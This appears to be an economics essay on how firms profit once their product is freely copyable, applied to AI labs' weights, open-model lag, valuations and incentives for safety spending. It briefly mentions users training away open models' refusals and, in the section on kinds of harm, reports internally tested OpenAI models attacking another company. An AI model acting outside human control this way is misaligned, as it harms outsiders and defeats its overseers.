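# How firms kept profits after their core product became freely copyable, and what it implies for AI labs' safety incentives

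## How free copying lowers prices, and where profit can remain

A firm that makes software, recordings, news or medicines spends most of its money creating the product, before the first sale. Each additional copy then costs very little to supply. The firm can earn well as long as nobody else supplies copies, but in all four industries others gained at least some ability to do so. Prices fell and some firms failed. The firms that kept earning usually sold something that went with the copied product, or kept copies off the market for a while.

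Frontier labs, the companies that train artificial intelligence (AI) models at or near the highest capability available, may come to face the same problem. A lab's main product is its model weights, the trained numbers that let anyone who has them run the model. Some developers already publish theirs as open-weight models, which anyone may download. If buyers came to see free models as just as good as paid ones, labs would have to find their profit elsewhere. Where they found it would affect which safety work paid for itself, such as testing models for dangerous behaviour or guarding them against theft and misuse. Older industries show where money came from once copying was easy, but they are an imperfect guide because a misused model, unlike a pirated song, might endanger people.

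### The price of a copy

Fixed cost is what a firm spends to create a product, however many units it sells. Marginal cost is the cost of making or serving one more unit. The margin is price minus marginal cost, and it funds research, safety work and profit. *Information Rules* (1998), by the economists Carl Shapiro and Hal Varian, described information as "costly to produce, but cheap to reproduce".

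A product is a commodity when buyers treat competing versions as interchangeable, so sellers compete on price. The French mathematician Joseph Bertrand analyzed this kind of competition in 1883, and economists call it Bertrand competition.

Suppose a firm spends $100 million writing a program. Delivering a copy costs $1, and five million people a year will buy one at $31. The firm makes $30 a copy, or $150 million a year, and recovers its investment in eight months. Now suppose a second firm gets a perfect copy on the day of release. It spent nothing on development and can also deliver for $1. If both charge $31, they split the buyers and make $75 million a year each. If the second firm charges $30 instead, it gets every buyer and makes $145 million. The first firm does best to respond with $29, the second with $28, and so on until the price reaches $1, below which they would lose money on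 every sale. At $1 the margin is zero, so the first firm never recovers its $100 million.

The first firm needs $21 a copy to break even within the year, but it cannot charge that much because its rival has no such need and will sell at $20. The size of the first firm's original cost doesn't affect the outcome, since that money is spent whatever price the firm now sets. Two sellers are enough for this result. In an example from a Macmillan microeconomics textbook, two neighbouring shops sell the same games console, which costs each of them $150. If both charge $175, each makes $12,500, but either could win the other's customers and make $24,990 by charging one cent less.

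The same thing happened to telephone directories. According to the lecture slides *Pricing Information* (1998), the telephone company Nynex charged $10,000 a disk for its New York directory in 1986. Two newcomers, ProCD and Digital Directory Assistance, then built their own directories with workers in China paid $3.50 a day. Their disks at first sold for about $200, and competition between them forced the price down to marginal cost.

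Prices rarely fall all the way to marginal cost, because the model assumes that costs are equal, that either seller could serve everybody, and that the copy arrives at once. If the original firm can deliver a copy for $1 and its rival needs $3, the original firm can charge $2.99 and keep the whole market, though at $10 million a year it would need a decade to recover its outlay. Where capacity is short, as it can be when each use of a product takes scarce machinery, prices may stay above marginal cost. *The Logic of Appropriability* (Winter, 2006) gives the value of a delay as (P − c)Δt, the margin multiplied by the time before imitators arrive, with the margin here summed over all the units sold. The program in the example loses money, even if it sells very well, unless it has at least eight months of lead time, the period between its release and the arrival of a copy good enough to replace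 it.

Buyers gain when free copying lowers prices. *Information Economics*, a National Academies Press primer, explains that any price above the cost of one more copy turns away people who would have paid that cost. It lists three ways of paying creators, which are a mark-up on each copy, a grant that covers the first copy, or a joint sale with another product, such as advertising. Mark-ups keep some buyers out, and grants weaken the link between what people want and what gets made. With advertising, a broadcaster has no reason to spend more on a programme that viewers would like better if no additional viewers would tune in. The advertising example is also relevant to safety, because whoever pays for a product has a large say in which of its qualities are worth improving.

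### What the four industries lost

The four industries did not lose the same thing, and their losses came at different speeds.

| Product | What sellers lost, and when | Cheap to copy? | Legal to copy? | Perfect substitute? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software | From the 1990s, the ability to charge for programs with a free, open-source rival, such as the Linux operating system (1991) | Yes | Yes for open-source code; otherwise only with the owner's licence | Often not, because users have files and habits tied to the old program |
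| Recorded music | From 1999, when the file-sharing service Napster opened, control over who could supply a recording | Yes | No | Nearly, for the sound itself |
| News | From the 1990s, exclusive use of their own reporting, as free websites carried copies and rewrites | Yes | Facts yes, wording mostly no | For the bare facts, yes |
| Medicines | On patent expiry, sole supply of a drug | Fairly, for simple pills | Yes, once patents no longer block it | Nearly, since a generic has the same active ingredient as the brand |

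Drug companies knew years in advance when they would lose exclusivity and could plan for it, while record companies had no such warning. Software sellers mostly lost to free programs that volunteers and companies had written from scratch to do the same job, so "copying" describes their case only loosely.

Bertrand's result holds only if copying is technically cheap, copying is legal, and buyers regard the copy as a perfect substitute. People often conflate these three conditions when they say that a product "can be copied."

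Napster's users could cheaply make near-perfect substitutes for recordings, but doing so was illegal. The record companies sued, and the service shut down in 2001. Illegality did not stop the copying, but it made supplying copies openly riskier and more expensive, which left room for a legal seller with a more convenient service. Copying telephone directories was legal, because the US Supreme Court ruled in 1991 that copyright does not cover a plain alphabetical list of names and numbers. Somebody still had to compile millions of entries, and that labour was the only protection Nynex had left. It was weak protection, because workers could be hired for $3.50 a day.

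Encyclopaedias are the awkward case, because Britannica lost sales without anyone copying its product. A printed *Encyclopaedia Britannica* cost $1,600. According to O'Reilly's *Pricing Information*, a chapter of Shapiro and Varian's book, Microsoft bought the rights to Funk & Wagnalls, a second-tier encyclopaedia, in 1992, put it on a CD and sold it to the public as Encarta for $49.95. Britannica's sales fell 83 percent between 1990 and 1996, according to the 1998 lecture slides. Some of that fall must have other causes, since it is measured from two years before Microsoft bought its text. Still, full copyright in a better product did not protect Britannica from a worse one at about a thirtieth of the price.

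The firm therefore can't charge more for the original than the price of the copy plus whatever buyers will pay for the difference between the two. If customers of the $100 million program would pay $5 extra for the original, the firm can charge $6 while the copy sells at $1. It collects $25 million a year and recovers its outlay in four years instead of eight months. Most of what a firm can do after copying begins is widen that difference or attach the product to something else that buyers cannot get for $1.

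### Teece's argument

In *Capturing Value From Technological Innovation*, a revised version of his 1986 article "Profiting from Technological Innovation", the economist David Teece asks why so many inventors end up poorer than their imitators. He starts from appropriability, which is how far an innovator can keep others from using or copying its innovation, by law or by secrecy. Appropriability is tight for the Coca-Cola syrup formula and loose for the simplex algorithm, a mathematical method for finding the best plan under constraints, because anyone who reads the algorithm can use it. Teece thought tight protection was the exception. Patents work fairly well for new chemical products and simple mechanical inventions, but competitors can often invent around patents at modest cost.

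Teece next argues that know-how earns nothing by itself. To make money from a new drug or machine, somebody has to manufacture, distribute, explain and repair it. These are complements, things people want more of when they have the product, as concerts are to songs. Teece's term is "complementary assets", which covers the factories and sales networks behind them. Some complements are general-purpose, such as the equipment for making running shoes, and a firm can hire them from many suppliers. Others are specialised, take years to build, and belong to a few companies.

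Together, the two steps make an argument close to Bertrand's. When imitation is easy, every competitor has the know-how, so none of them can charge for it. Buyers still need the complement. If many firms supply it, competition drives down its price too, and customers keep nearly all of the gain. If only a few firms control it, they can charge for it, and the profit goes to them whether or not they invented anything. Teece gives the example of heart pacemakers, where the technology was easy to imitate, so the firms with the best access to specialised marketing won.

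*Appropriability Strategies to Capture Value from Innovation* (Ceccagnoli and Rothaermel, 2016) works through the combinations with more recent cases. TiVo, which launched its digital television recorder in 1999, had some strong patents, but the recorder combined well-known parts that others could take apart and imitate. Cable and satellite companies, which already had the subscribers, rented out their own recorders with their service contracts and took most of the profit. Chip design companies, by contrast, have well-protected designs and can hire factories to make their chips, so they keep most of the value.

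Winter adds two qualifications. A large firm may not need a patent if it can use an invention across its own operations, as a manufacturer does with a cheaper process. An innovator also needs only enough of the value it creates to cover its costs, which is 5 percent if the $100 million program is worth $2 billion to the world. Teece (2018) updated the framework in *Profiting from innovation in the digital economy*, where he wrote that pioneers of very widely used technologies, including AI, tend to receive only a tiny fraction of the value they create. He noted that deep-learning software was often open source, so a firm using it would need valuable complements, above all large quantities of high-quality training data and a distinct product or service.

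This literature is weak in how it selects cases. Lists of innovators who lost to imitators do not show how often innovators lose, and Teece himself cites Intel and Genentech as pioneers that kept their lead for decades. The framework also risks being circular, because one can nearly always find, in hindsight, some complement that the winner had and the loser lacked. It is most useful where an observer could have named the scarce complement beforehand.

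### EMI and the CT scanner

Teece's best-known case is EMI, a British company with businesses in records, films and electronics. One of its engineers, Godfrey Hounsfield, developed the computed tomography (CT) scanner, which combines X-ray readings from many angles into an image of a slice through the body. *How CT happened* (Schulz, Stein and Pelc, 2021) puts the total funding behind the first scan of a live patient, in October 1971, at £69,000. By 1976 medical electronics supplied almost 20 percent of EMI's pre-tax income, according to *Playing leap-frog with Elephants* (Mitchell, 1991), a business-school case on the company. By 1980 EMI had left the scanner business.

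In Teece's account, EMI's CT scanner was far more sophisticated than the equipment hospitals were used to, so buyers needed a lot of training and servicing. EMI could not provide these and was slow to see that they mattered. Competitors could take the machine apart and reproduce its essential features. General Electric and Technicare, both experienced sellers of medical equipment, had the technical skill and a reputation for service. General Electric began taking orders in 1976. By 1978 Technicare had passed EMI in market share, and General Electric soon passed Technicare. In 1979 Thorn Electrical Industries rescued EMI, and Godfrey Hounsfield, who had invented the scanner there, shared the Nobel Prize that October.

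Later histories complicate this account. EMI did build complements, but too few. Mitchell describes a five-person American sales and service operation by the end of 1974 and a Chicago assembly plant two years later, while the order backlog exceeded a year. The company lost its American lead in 1976, won it back in 1977 and then lost it for good. In Japan, EMI used Toshiba as its distributor and licensed the design to it, and by early 1978 Toshiba was developing its own scanner from that design. Rivals also did more than copy. New entrants brought out each of the next three generations of scanner, and EMI's British and American laboratories disagreed over which to follow. Schulz and colleagues also stress that American limits on hospital purchases cut demand in a market that made up two-thirds of world sales. EMI's patents, which most competitors had at first ignored, eventually earned its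 successor company many tens of millions of pounds in licence fees.

EMI's history is better evidence for Teece's claim about who keeps the profit than for Bertrand pricing, because scanners were never a commodity in those years and prices did not collapse. The table of early manufacturers compiled by Schulz and colleagues shows this more clearly than EMI's own story does. Only one of the eight companies from outside medicine, Imatron, was still selling scanners after 1984, while seven of the eight that already sold medical imaging equipment were still in the business in the 1990s. Several of the outsiders had excellent designs. American Science & Engineering, for example, introduced the fourth-generation scanner, delivered five machines and sold the design to Pfizer. But hospitals had learned to avoid newcomers because early failures had left some of them with expensive machines that nobody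 could repair, so they wanted a supplier that would still exist in five years as well as a good picture.

### Ways of earning after the copy

Firms in industries whose products were copied, and in some neighbouring industries, have relied on six main strategies. Most involve controlling a complement or widening the difference between the original and the copy.

- A firm can give the product away, or accept that others do, and sell services around it such as support, hosting and maintenance.
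- It can own something scarce that customers need besides the copy, as a musician owns the right to appear at her own concerts, and as a cloud company owns the chips on which AI models run.
- A trusted brand lets a firm charge more for a product that is chemically or functionally the same as its cheaper rivals.
- Switching costs, meaning what a customer loses in money, time or data by moving to a rival, can hold customers in place after a cheaper equivalent appears.
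- Publishers can sell their readers' attention to advertisers, or sell access to a whole bundle by subscription, when no single article would fetch a price.
- Finally, a firm can delay the copies through patents, secrecy or contracts, or release new versions faster than imitators can catch up.

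## How close AI model weights are to being a commodity

Frontier labs will need the strategies above only if free models can replace paid ones. By late 2026, free models could do this for some work. Anyone could download a model about as good as the best paid ones of several months earlier, and many companies rented out access to such models cheaply. The newest closed models, which customers can use only through servers run by the developer or a partner, cost much more, but their sales were still growing fast.

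### What a download gives the user

Kimi K3, which the Chinese developer Moonshot AI released in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion weights. They are free to download, but at one byte each they fill 2.8 terabytes, far more than the memory of a single AI chip. To run the model, a user needs a cluster of chips or has to rent time on one, and every answer uses computing power.

In return, users can run open-weight models privately, adapt them to a task and rely on them not to change, according to *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a July 2026 study by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI). The coding company Cursor built its Composer 2.5 model on an earlier Kimi model. The developer can no longer monitor use, ban a customer or withdraw the model, and users can often train away the model's refusals.

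Downloaded model weights lack much of what customers pay a lab for. They come without the training data or the software that lets a model search a company's files or run code, and they don't improve unless the developer publishes a newer version. Peterson (2026), in *Is the business of frontier AI companies selling tokens?*, adds that developers may stop releasing open weights, especially if they catch up with the frontier.

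Several companies can host the same open weights and so sell nearly identical products. This part of the market already resembles Bertrand competition, and Peterson cites research showing that some customers switch between hosts of the same model when prices change.

### How distillation works

A rival can copy some of a closed model's abilities without obtaining its weights. In distillation, a developer sends a strong model (the teacher) many questions, collects the answers, and trains its own model (the student) to produce similar ones. In the classic form, the student also learns from the probabilities the teacher assigned to the words it did not choose. Closed labs usually show customers little more than the finished text, so an outsider's student has less to learn from.

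The answers are cheap. Labs bill by the token, which is a word or a piece of one, and Anthropic charges $20 per million output tokens for its Claude Opus 5.5 model. A million answers of 2,000 tokens each would cost $40,000, plus a smaller sum for the questions.

A student model trained on another model's answers learns the skills it can pick up from them, such as how to lay out a proof or fix a program. It learns little about subjects the copier never asked about, and nothing directly from reasoning steps that the lab hides. The student also has to be capable already, so the copier still pays for most of its training. The copier decides which answers to keep, so the teacher's refusals carry over only if the copier wants them. Labs' terms of use generally forbid this kind of copying.

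### How far behind open models are

Epoch AI, a research organisation, estimated in May 2026 that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by four months on average since January. It compared models on its Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many standard tests into one scale. For each day from 1 January to 28 May, it took the highest-scoring open model then available and found the latest date on which the leading model was not significantly better than it.

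That rule is lenient. It counts an open model as level with an older leader if the open model comes out ahead in at least 5 percent of the index recalculations, which use resampled scores. When the analysts required a strictly higher score, the lag grew to six months. The average difference was 8 points, about the same as the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released more than eight months apart. Epoch's previous estimate of the lag, for January 2023 to October 2025, was three months.

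Epoch gives two reasons why four months may be too short. The first is that open models tend to do worse on private benchmarks, whose questions outsiders cannot see. In 2026, open models reached a given score roughly 4 to 6 months after the first closed model on nine public benchmarks, and 8 to 10 months after it on eight private ones. Developers may be tuning their models to the public tests, on purpose or by accident. Testing conditions could also explain part of the longer lag on private benchmarks. Testers who want to protect their questions run Chinese models through outside hosts, and a badly configured host lowers the score. Some questions from a few of the private tests had also been exposed to closed labs.

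The other reason is that these comparisons leave out unreleased models, some of which labs hold back for safety, commercial or competitive reasons. These models have little effect on today's prices because nobody can buy them, but a closed lab may have a longer lead than the figures show.

Open models' estimated lag is somewhat longer for cyber ability, meaning skill at finding and exploiting weaknesses in computer systems. AISI gave each model up to five attempts at each of 70 short tasks. GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026, did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, released four months earlier. AISI also ran a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network, which it thought would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got only as far as Opus 4.5, released almost seven months before it. AISI therefore estimates a lag of 4 to 7 months, compared with 6 to 10 months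 for open models released between January and September 2025. It regards the network exercise as weaker evidence because it has fewer such exercises than short tasks. The comparison is also of little use for predicting when open models will match Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, two closed models that made unusually large jumps in April 2026.

In October, Z.ai's newer GLM-5.3 matched the level the best closed models had reached 6 to 7 months earlier on an index of cyber benchmarks, according to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*. AISI used different tests, so the two results do not show that the gap widened over the summer. CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI models, judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the strongest open-weight model on cyber when it came out, but significantly weaker than the best closed American models.

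None of these lags is quite the same as lead time, because a copy can be good enough for one job long before it is good enough for another. A year ago, open models may already have been good enough to sort customer emails, but a buyer who needs a week of unsupervised programming may want the best model available even if open models are only six months behind.

### Tokens and dollars

Usage is one sign of how many buyers find open-weight models good enough. Peterson cites a July 2026 report from Vercel, a cloud platform that gives developers access to many companies' models. In that report, open-weight models made up 29 percent of volume. Vercel's customers are developers who can easily change models, so the figure is probably not typical of all buyers.

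Open models' share of spending must be much smaller than their share of tokens, because their tokens cost less. AISI's costs for a run of 100 million tokens allow a rough estimate. At advertised prices, the run cost about $85 on Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 on GLM-5.2 and $1.19 on DeepSeek V4-Pro, another Chinese open-weight model. If every closed token cost what Opus did and every open token what GLM-5.2 did, open models' 29 percent of tokens would account for 18 percent of spending. At DeepSeek's price, they would account for less than 1 percent. The real share could be above 18 percent, because closed labs also sell cheap small models. Token counts are a poor guide to spending among closed models too. On Vercel, OpenAI's token volume nearly doubled between June and July 2026, while its value at published prices rose about 15 percent.

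Anthropic's accounts show what a closed lab can still earn. The company filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus for its first public sale of shares, on 26 October. Rijo (2026) reports in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* that it had revenue of $16.3 billion and an operating loss of $693 million in the first half of 2026. An amendment a week later added the third quarter, when revenue was $17.0 billion, twelve times that of a year earlier, and the operating loss was $567 million. Anthropic attributed the loss mainly to $5.0 billion of computing rented at short notice and high prices, and to $2.0 billion of non-cash charges for matching employees' charitable donations. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* that, without share-based pay and the donation charges, the operating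 margin was 15 percent, down from 19 percent in the second quarter.

Operating margin subtracts research spending as well as the cost of serving customers, so the margin on each sale is larger. *Anthropic*, a profile of the lab by the research company Sacra, puts its total computing and infrastructure expense for the quarter at $9.9 billion. Some of that went to developing new models, but even if all of it had gone to serving customers, computing would have taken only 58 cents of each dollar of revenue. Anthropic has other costs of sale, including the fees of the cloud companies that resell its models, but its prices were clearly some way above marginal cost. Those prices were under some pressure, as cuts and discounts reduced revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters, or about 3.5 percent of third-quarter sales.

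Anthropic's customer figures point to both strength and exposure. Customers from a year earlier were spending about nine times as much as they had then. About 11,900 customers, each bringing in at least $100,000 over twelve months, supplied 74 percent of revenue. The five largest accounted for about 25 percent in the first nine months of 2026, though none exceeded 10 percent. Customers of that size can afford to test every rival and bargain hard. Anthropic estimated that customers who broke its usage policy or commercial terms supplied 5 to 7 percent of its revenue, so enforcing its rules reduces its sales.

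### The case for a price war

Princeton researchers Narayanan and Kapur argue in *Up the Stack* that none of this will last if labs go on selling mainly model output. They expect competition to push the price of a token towards the cost of producing it, and think AI meets Bertrand's conditions unusually well.

Leading AI models have become similar, but customers were still paying a large premium for the best one. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have all stayed at the frontier with models that perform alike, and customers can compare them on hundreds of public benchmarks. For a growing share of tasks, buyers do not need a frontier model at all. Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* (2026) describes companies balking at the size of their AI bills in June. Yet Anthropic charged $50 per million output tokens for Fable 5.1, five times its price for Sonnet 5.5, and buyers who thought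 the two interchangeable would have had no reason to pay it.

A price war also requires sellers with similar costs. Narayanan and Kapur think labs' costs are similar because research ideas spread quickly and the labs have adopted each new training method at nearly the same time. They expect costs to become even closer if progress at the frontier slows and serving customers becomes the main expense. The assumption of similar costs looks weaker for Google, which designs its own chips, than for labs that rent most of their computing.

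Sellers must also be able to serve the whole market. Unlike a railway with a local monopoly, a model can answer customers anywhere, but only if the lab has enough computing power. SemiAnalysis, a research firm that follows the chip industry, argues that the shortage of computing power will keep labs' margins high. Anthropic's third quarter supports that for now, since a lab that is paying extra for chips cannot easily take all of a rival's customers. Narayanan and Kapur reply that new data centres and more efficient software will end the shortage. Anthropic alone has committed about $895 billion, nearly all of it for computing and infrastructure, with half due before 2031. Contracts like these could make a later price war worse. Peterson cites a Reuters report that Anthropic would owe about 80 percent of an earlier total whether or not it used the capacity. Running chips that a lab has to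 pay for anyway costs little more than leaving them idle, so a lab short of customers would gain from almost any sale.

The remaining premises concern prices and switching. Labs can change prices at will, and Narayanan and Kapur think collusion is unlikely while cheaper models compete just below the frontier. Switching is easy because routing tools let a program send its requests to any developer's model. For example, Sacra says that Spellbook, which sells contract-review software, recently moved much of its model spending to OpenAI after Anthropic launched a competing legal product.

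Narayanan and Kapur also cite the telecom companies of the late 1990s, which expanded fibre capacity 186,000-fold in seven years. Prices crashed, and investors lost roughly $2 trillion. Their colleague Mihir Kshirsagar blames regulation more than competition for the thin profits of railways, power and telecom companies, which would make those cases a poorer guide to AI. Narayanan and Kapur calculate that the labs could not make up for thin margins by selling more. They use estimates that the industry will invest $4 to $8 trillion in AI infrastructure by the early 2030s. Recovering that over five years at a 5 percent net margin would require $16 to $32 trillion of revenue a year, and the upper figure is a quarter of world output.

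The more serious reply is that the frontier keeps moving. A lab that releases a better model every few months regains its lead before rivals can copy the previous one. Narayanan and Kapur accept this, and describe labs as stuck on an upgrade treadmill, reinvesting their revenue in ever more expensive training. They expect a price war when progress slows, but do not say when that will be. Anthropic is planning for faster progress. According to Mowshowitz's reading in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), the core of the company's business plan is to have AI improve its own successors, and the company expects to lose to rivals if this fails. Narayanan and Kapur consider a runaway lead from such self-improvement highly implausible.

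Their argument is best read as a forecast about a mature market, so the 2026 accounts cannot refute it, though the accounts do show that the price war had not started. The authors themselves expect labs to escape a price war by selling products that customers find hard to leave.

### What the valuations assume

Investors are betting that the margins will survive. Peterson calculates the revenue OpenAI and Anthropic would each need in ten years to justify the valuations investors accepted, which were $852 billion for OpenAI in March 2026 and $965 billion for Anthropic in May.

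The method adds up the cash a company would produce each year, discounting later cash more heavily. At a discount rate of 15 percent, a dollar due in a year is worth 87 cents today. In Peterson's main case, revenue grows at a steady rate from its 2026 level, and the cash margin, the share of revenue left as cash, rises from minus 10 percent to 25 percent by year ten. After that, cash grows at 2 percent a year indefinitely. OpenAI then needs revenue of $1.32 trillion in year ten and Anthropic $1.47 trillion, for a total of $2.79 trillion. With a 10 percent discount rate and a 40 percent cash margin, the total drops to $733 billion. Sacra estimates that Anthropic's annualized revenue was $80 billion in October 2026, so it would have to grow roughly eighteenfold in the main case and fivefold in the second.

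OpenAI's cash flow in year ten would be $330 billion. If it grew 2 percent a year from then on, the later cash flows would be worth about $2.6 trillion at that date and $640 billion today, three quarters of the whole valuation. A buyer at that price is therefore counting mostly on profits after about 2036, by which time Narayanan and Kapur think competition may well have removed them. To produce their year-ten cash at a 5 percent margin, the two companies would need about $14 trillion of revenue a year, more than a tenth of world output today.

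Anthropic's valuation has since risen, and so has the revenue needed to justify it. The company sold shares in November at $83 each, which valued it at about $1.5 trillion (Inquisitr, *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 a share, above planned range*, 2026). Its value briefly passed $2 trillion on the first day of trading (Constantin, *Anthropic shares jump 34% at open in record Nasdaq debut*, 2026). Peterson had tested a case with Anthropic at $2 trillion and OpenAI at $1.43 trillion, in which the two companies would need combined revenue of $5.4 trillion, or $1.4 trillion on the easier assumptions.

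These results depend heavily on the discount rate and on what happens after the tenth year, both of which Peterson had to assume. A high share price also does not show that the weights will stay scarce. Investors may expect income from other sources, such as royalties on drugs that AI helps to discover, or they may be wrong.

### What would count as a commodity

Cheaper computing lowers token prices even when margins hold, so falling prices would not show that model weights have become a commodity. Rising use of open models would not show it either, if people mainly used them for work that nobody would have paid a closed lab to do.

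The price of a new leading model would be better evidence. If weights were a commodity, a lab that released the best model could charge little more than hosts charge for the best open one, and open models' share of spending would approach their share of tokens. A lab's revenue would also fall towards the cost of serving its customers if chips were plentiful, since a shortage can hold prices up.

By that standard, weights a year or so behind the frontier were close to being a commodity in late 2026, but the newest ones were not. That could change even if no lab made a mistake. If open models came within a few weeks of the frontier, or progress slowed enough that last year's model could do nearly every job, a lab would have too little time to recover the cost of training before the price fell.

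## What makes a firm spend money on safety

A lab's profit margin funds its safety work and may also give it a reason to do that work. Testing a model for dangerous behaviour, guarding its weights and watching for misuse all cost money, and customers usually wouldn't notice if a lab did less. A firm that cares only about profit will pay for these things when neglecting them would cost it more, which depends partly on who gets hurt.

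### Three kinds of harm

An AI system's mistakes harm the business that buys it. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) uses the example of a travel agency whose chatbot gives unqualified legal advice when a traveller asks about cancelling a booking. The mistake damages the reputation of the agency, which is the AI provider's customer.

Third-party harm falls on people who didn't buy the product. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review of research on general-purpose AI, gives the example of sexual imagery made without the consent of the person it shows. The user got the image they wanted, so they have no reason to complain to the developer.

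Loss-of-control harm comes from an AI system acting outside human control. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that models it was testing internally had attacked another company (Booth, 2026, *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model*). The victim was also an outsider, so this kind of harm overlaps with the other two. It needs its own name because no user asks for it, and refusing requests or banning bad customers therefore does little to prevent it. A model can cause it before release, when it has no customers.

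### The price of being careful

In *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance*, Klein and Leffler (1981) asked when a firm will keep a promise about quality if buyers cannot check it before paying and no court will enforce it. They assumed that managers care only about money, not honesty, so a firm's only reason to keep its promise is that disappointed customers will not come back.

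Suppose careful work costs a firm $10 per customer per year (H), and careless work costs $8 (L). Customers cannot tell at the time of purchase which they are getting. Skimping for a year saves H − L, or $2. If customers find out, they leave for good, and the firm loses its margin, the price p minus H, in every later year. At an interest rate r that stream of margins is worth (p − H)/r today, so at 10 percent the loss of $1 a year costs the firm $10. Let q be the chance that customers find out about a year's skimping. Care pays if the expected loss is at least as large as the saving:

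q(p − H)/r ≥ H − L

Solving for the price gives

p ≥ H + r(H − L)/q

If every careless year is discovered (q = 1), the price must be at least $10.20. If only one in fifty is discovered (q = 0.02), it must be at least $20, twice the $10 cost of careful work.

At a commodity price of $10, the firm has no margin, so it loses nothing when customers leave. Skimping earns it $2 whatever q is. Klein and Leffler concluded that firms always cheat at the competitive price. Buyers who work this out will pay only $8, the price of the lowest quality they can verify, and the careful version disappears from the market.

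A price that stays above cost restores the incentive to be careful. Klein and Leffler compare this premium to "protection money". A rival cannot win customers by undercutting it, because buyers know that at a lower price the rival would have no reason to be careful. This step is the most likely to fail for AI, because it requires buyers who know roughly what care costs and who distrust a low price. A company that can rent an open-weight model for a small fraction of the price of a closed one may only compare how well the two do its work.

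Klein and Leffler worked out only the case in which all buyers learn of a lapse at once. Adding q to the formula extends their result, in line with their remark that poorer communication among buyers would raise the premium. The formula also holds sales fixed, whereas in their paper a cheating firm expands its output to exploit the high price. A high enough price still deters cheating unless the expansion exceeds about twenty times honest output, at an interest rate of 5 percent.

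According to the paper, H should include only costs that the firm could avoid by closing down. If a lab has signed computing contracts it cannot exit, a price that merely covers those contracts already gives it something to lose. A price war of the kind Narayanan and Kapur expect, where prices fall to the cost of running the chips, would remove that incentive. In the paper, firms that expect to grow also need a smaller premium, because the future sales at risk are larger than today's. This favours a lab whose revenue has just grown twelvefold in a year.

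A firm that knows when its business will end has no future sales to protect in its final year, so no price gives it a reason to take care then. Buyers who know the date will not trust it in the year before either. If the end date is uncertain, a high enough price can still reward care, but it must be higher than if the business were sure to continue. Suppose the firm in the example thinks there is an even chance each year that a free copy will wipe out its margin for good. Future margins are then worth much less to it, and the lowest price that rewards care rises from $10.20 to $12.40 if every lapse is discovered, and from $20 to $130 if only one careless year in fifty is.

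### Five incentives

Margin and the chance of discovery are two of five conditions that affect how much a profit-seeking firm will spend on safety.

| Safety incentive | What it means | Favours safety spending when |
|---|---|---|
| Margin at stake | The profit a firm would lose if customers left | The margin is large and likely to last |
| Visibility of failures | The chance that others notice a lapse and trace it to the firm | Lapses come to light quickly |
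| Who bears the harm | Whether the people hurt can make the firm pay | The victims are customers, or can sue |
| Cost of delay | What the firm loses by testing for longer before release | Rivals cannot use the time to overtake it |
| Control over how the product is used | Whether the firm can monitor, restrict or withdraw what it sold | The product stays on the firm's own servers |

Buyers of AI models can see some failures much more easily than others. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a study in which researchers trained language models to sound warmer. The retrained models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as giving unsafe medical advice, yet their benchmark scores were similar to those of more reliable models, so a customer comparing scores would have had no warning. Rare failures are even harder to spot. If a failure happens once in millions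 of conversations, buyers may have almost no chance of noticing the risk until it happens.

Pollution mostly harms neighbours and the general public, so it provides evidence on how firms fare when the harm falls on people other than their customers. Karpoff, Lott and Wehrly (2005), in *The Reputational Penalties for Environmental Violations*, measured how much market value companies lost when they broke environmental rules. The losses were about the same size as the legal penalties, so little of the loss could be attributed to damaged reputation. Brady, Evans and Wehrly (2019), in *Reputational penalties for environmental violations*, confirmed the result and then repeated the analysis on more recent cases. Share prices fell by less, and the reputational loss was again insignificant on average. Customers did not punish polluters for harming other people enough for investors to notice. The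 finding is an average over ordinary violations, and a frightening AI accident might provoke a stronger reaction.

Winter's formula for the value of lead time also gives a rough cost of delay. If a program earns $150 million a year and a rival's copy will appear on a fixed date, each month of extra testing costs the owner $12.5 million. If the rival can start copying only after release, the owner mostly gets the same money a month later. Economists' models of races cover a third case, in which the rival reaches the market first. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites this as a reason for labs to cut testing short, since less cautious competitors may take their customers.

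A lab with a large margin therefore has more to lose from a scandal, but it also gives up more profit for each week it holds a model back. The formula for p leaves out the profit lost to delay, so it is a better guide to spending on routine care than to decisions about when to release.

### Labs and the companies that build on them

Many of a lab's customers are companies that build its model into their own products, and they can spend money on safety too. Tsoy, a researcher at the Bulgarian institute INSAIT, models one AI provider that serves several competing firms, such as travel agencies.

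The provider first decides how much safety training to give its model, for instance by collecting more examples of how it should behave. Each client then bargains with the provider over a fee. After that, clients can add their own safety training before they compete for customers. More training data makes accidents rarer, but each additional batch helps less than the one before.

Only the clients bear the losses from accidents, through damaged reputations or fines. The provider still has a reason to invest in safety, because clients will pay more for a safer model. But it receives only part of what the added safety is worth to them, and its bargaining power is the share it receives. A provider with more bargaining power therefore invests more in safety.

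An example with invented numbers shows why the provider may collect too little safety data. Suppose it has ten clients, and a unit of safety data costs $1 million whoever collects it. The provider's data is general, so it suits each client less well than the client's own. Suppose n units from the provider are worth √n of the client's own, so 25 of them do as much for a travel agency as 5 it collected itself. Because all ten clients benefit, the provider and its clients together do best if the provider collects 25 units. But if its bargaining power is one half, it stops at 6.25 units, which are worth only 2.5 of each client's own.

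The clients then make up the difference. If each wants the equivalent of 20 units in total, it collects 17.5 itself instead of 15. The final products are as safe as before, but the work costs $6.25 million more overall, because the provider saves $18.75 million while the ten clients spend an extra $25 million. The clients would all gain by paying the provider to do more, but they bargain separately, and Tsoy finds that the payment does not arise on its own.

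Clients add safety only up to the point where it pays them. A provider whose work serves enough clients may supply more safety than any one of them would buy alone. If it had been supplying the equivalent of 30 units and then stopped spending on safety, each client would add only 20, and safety would fall by a third.

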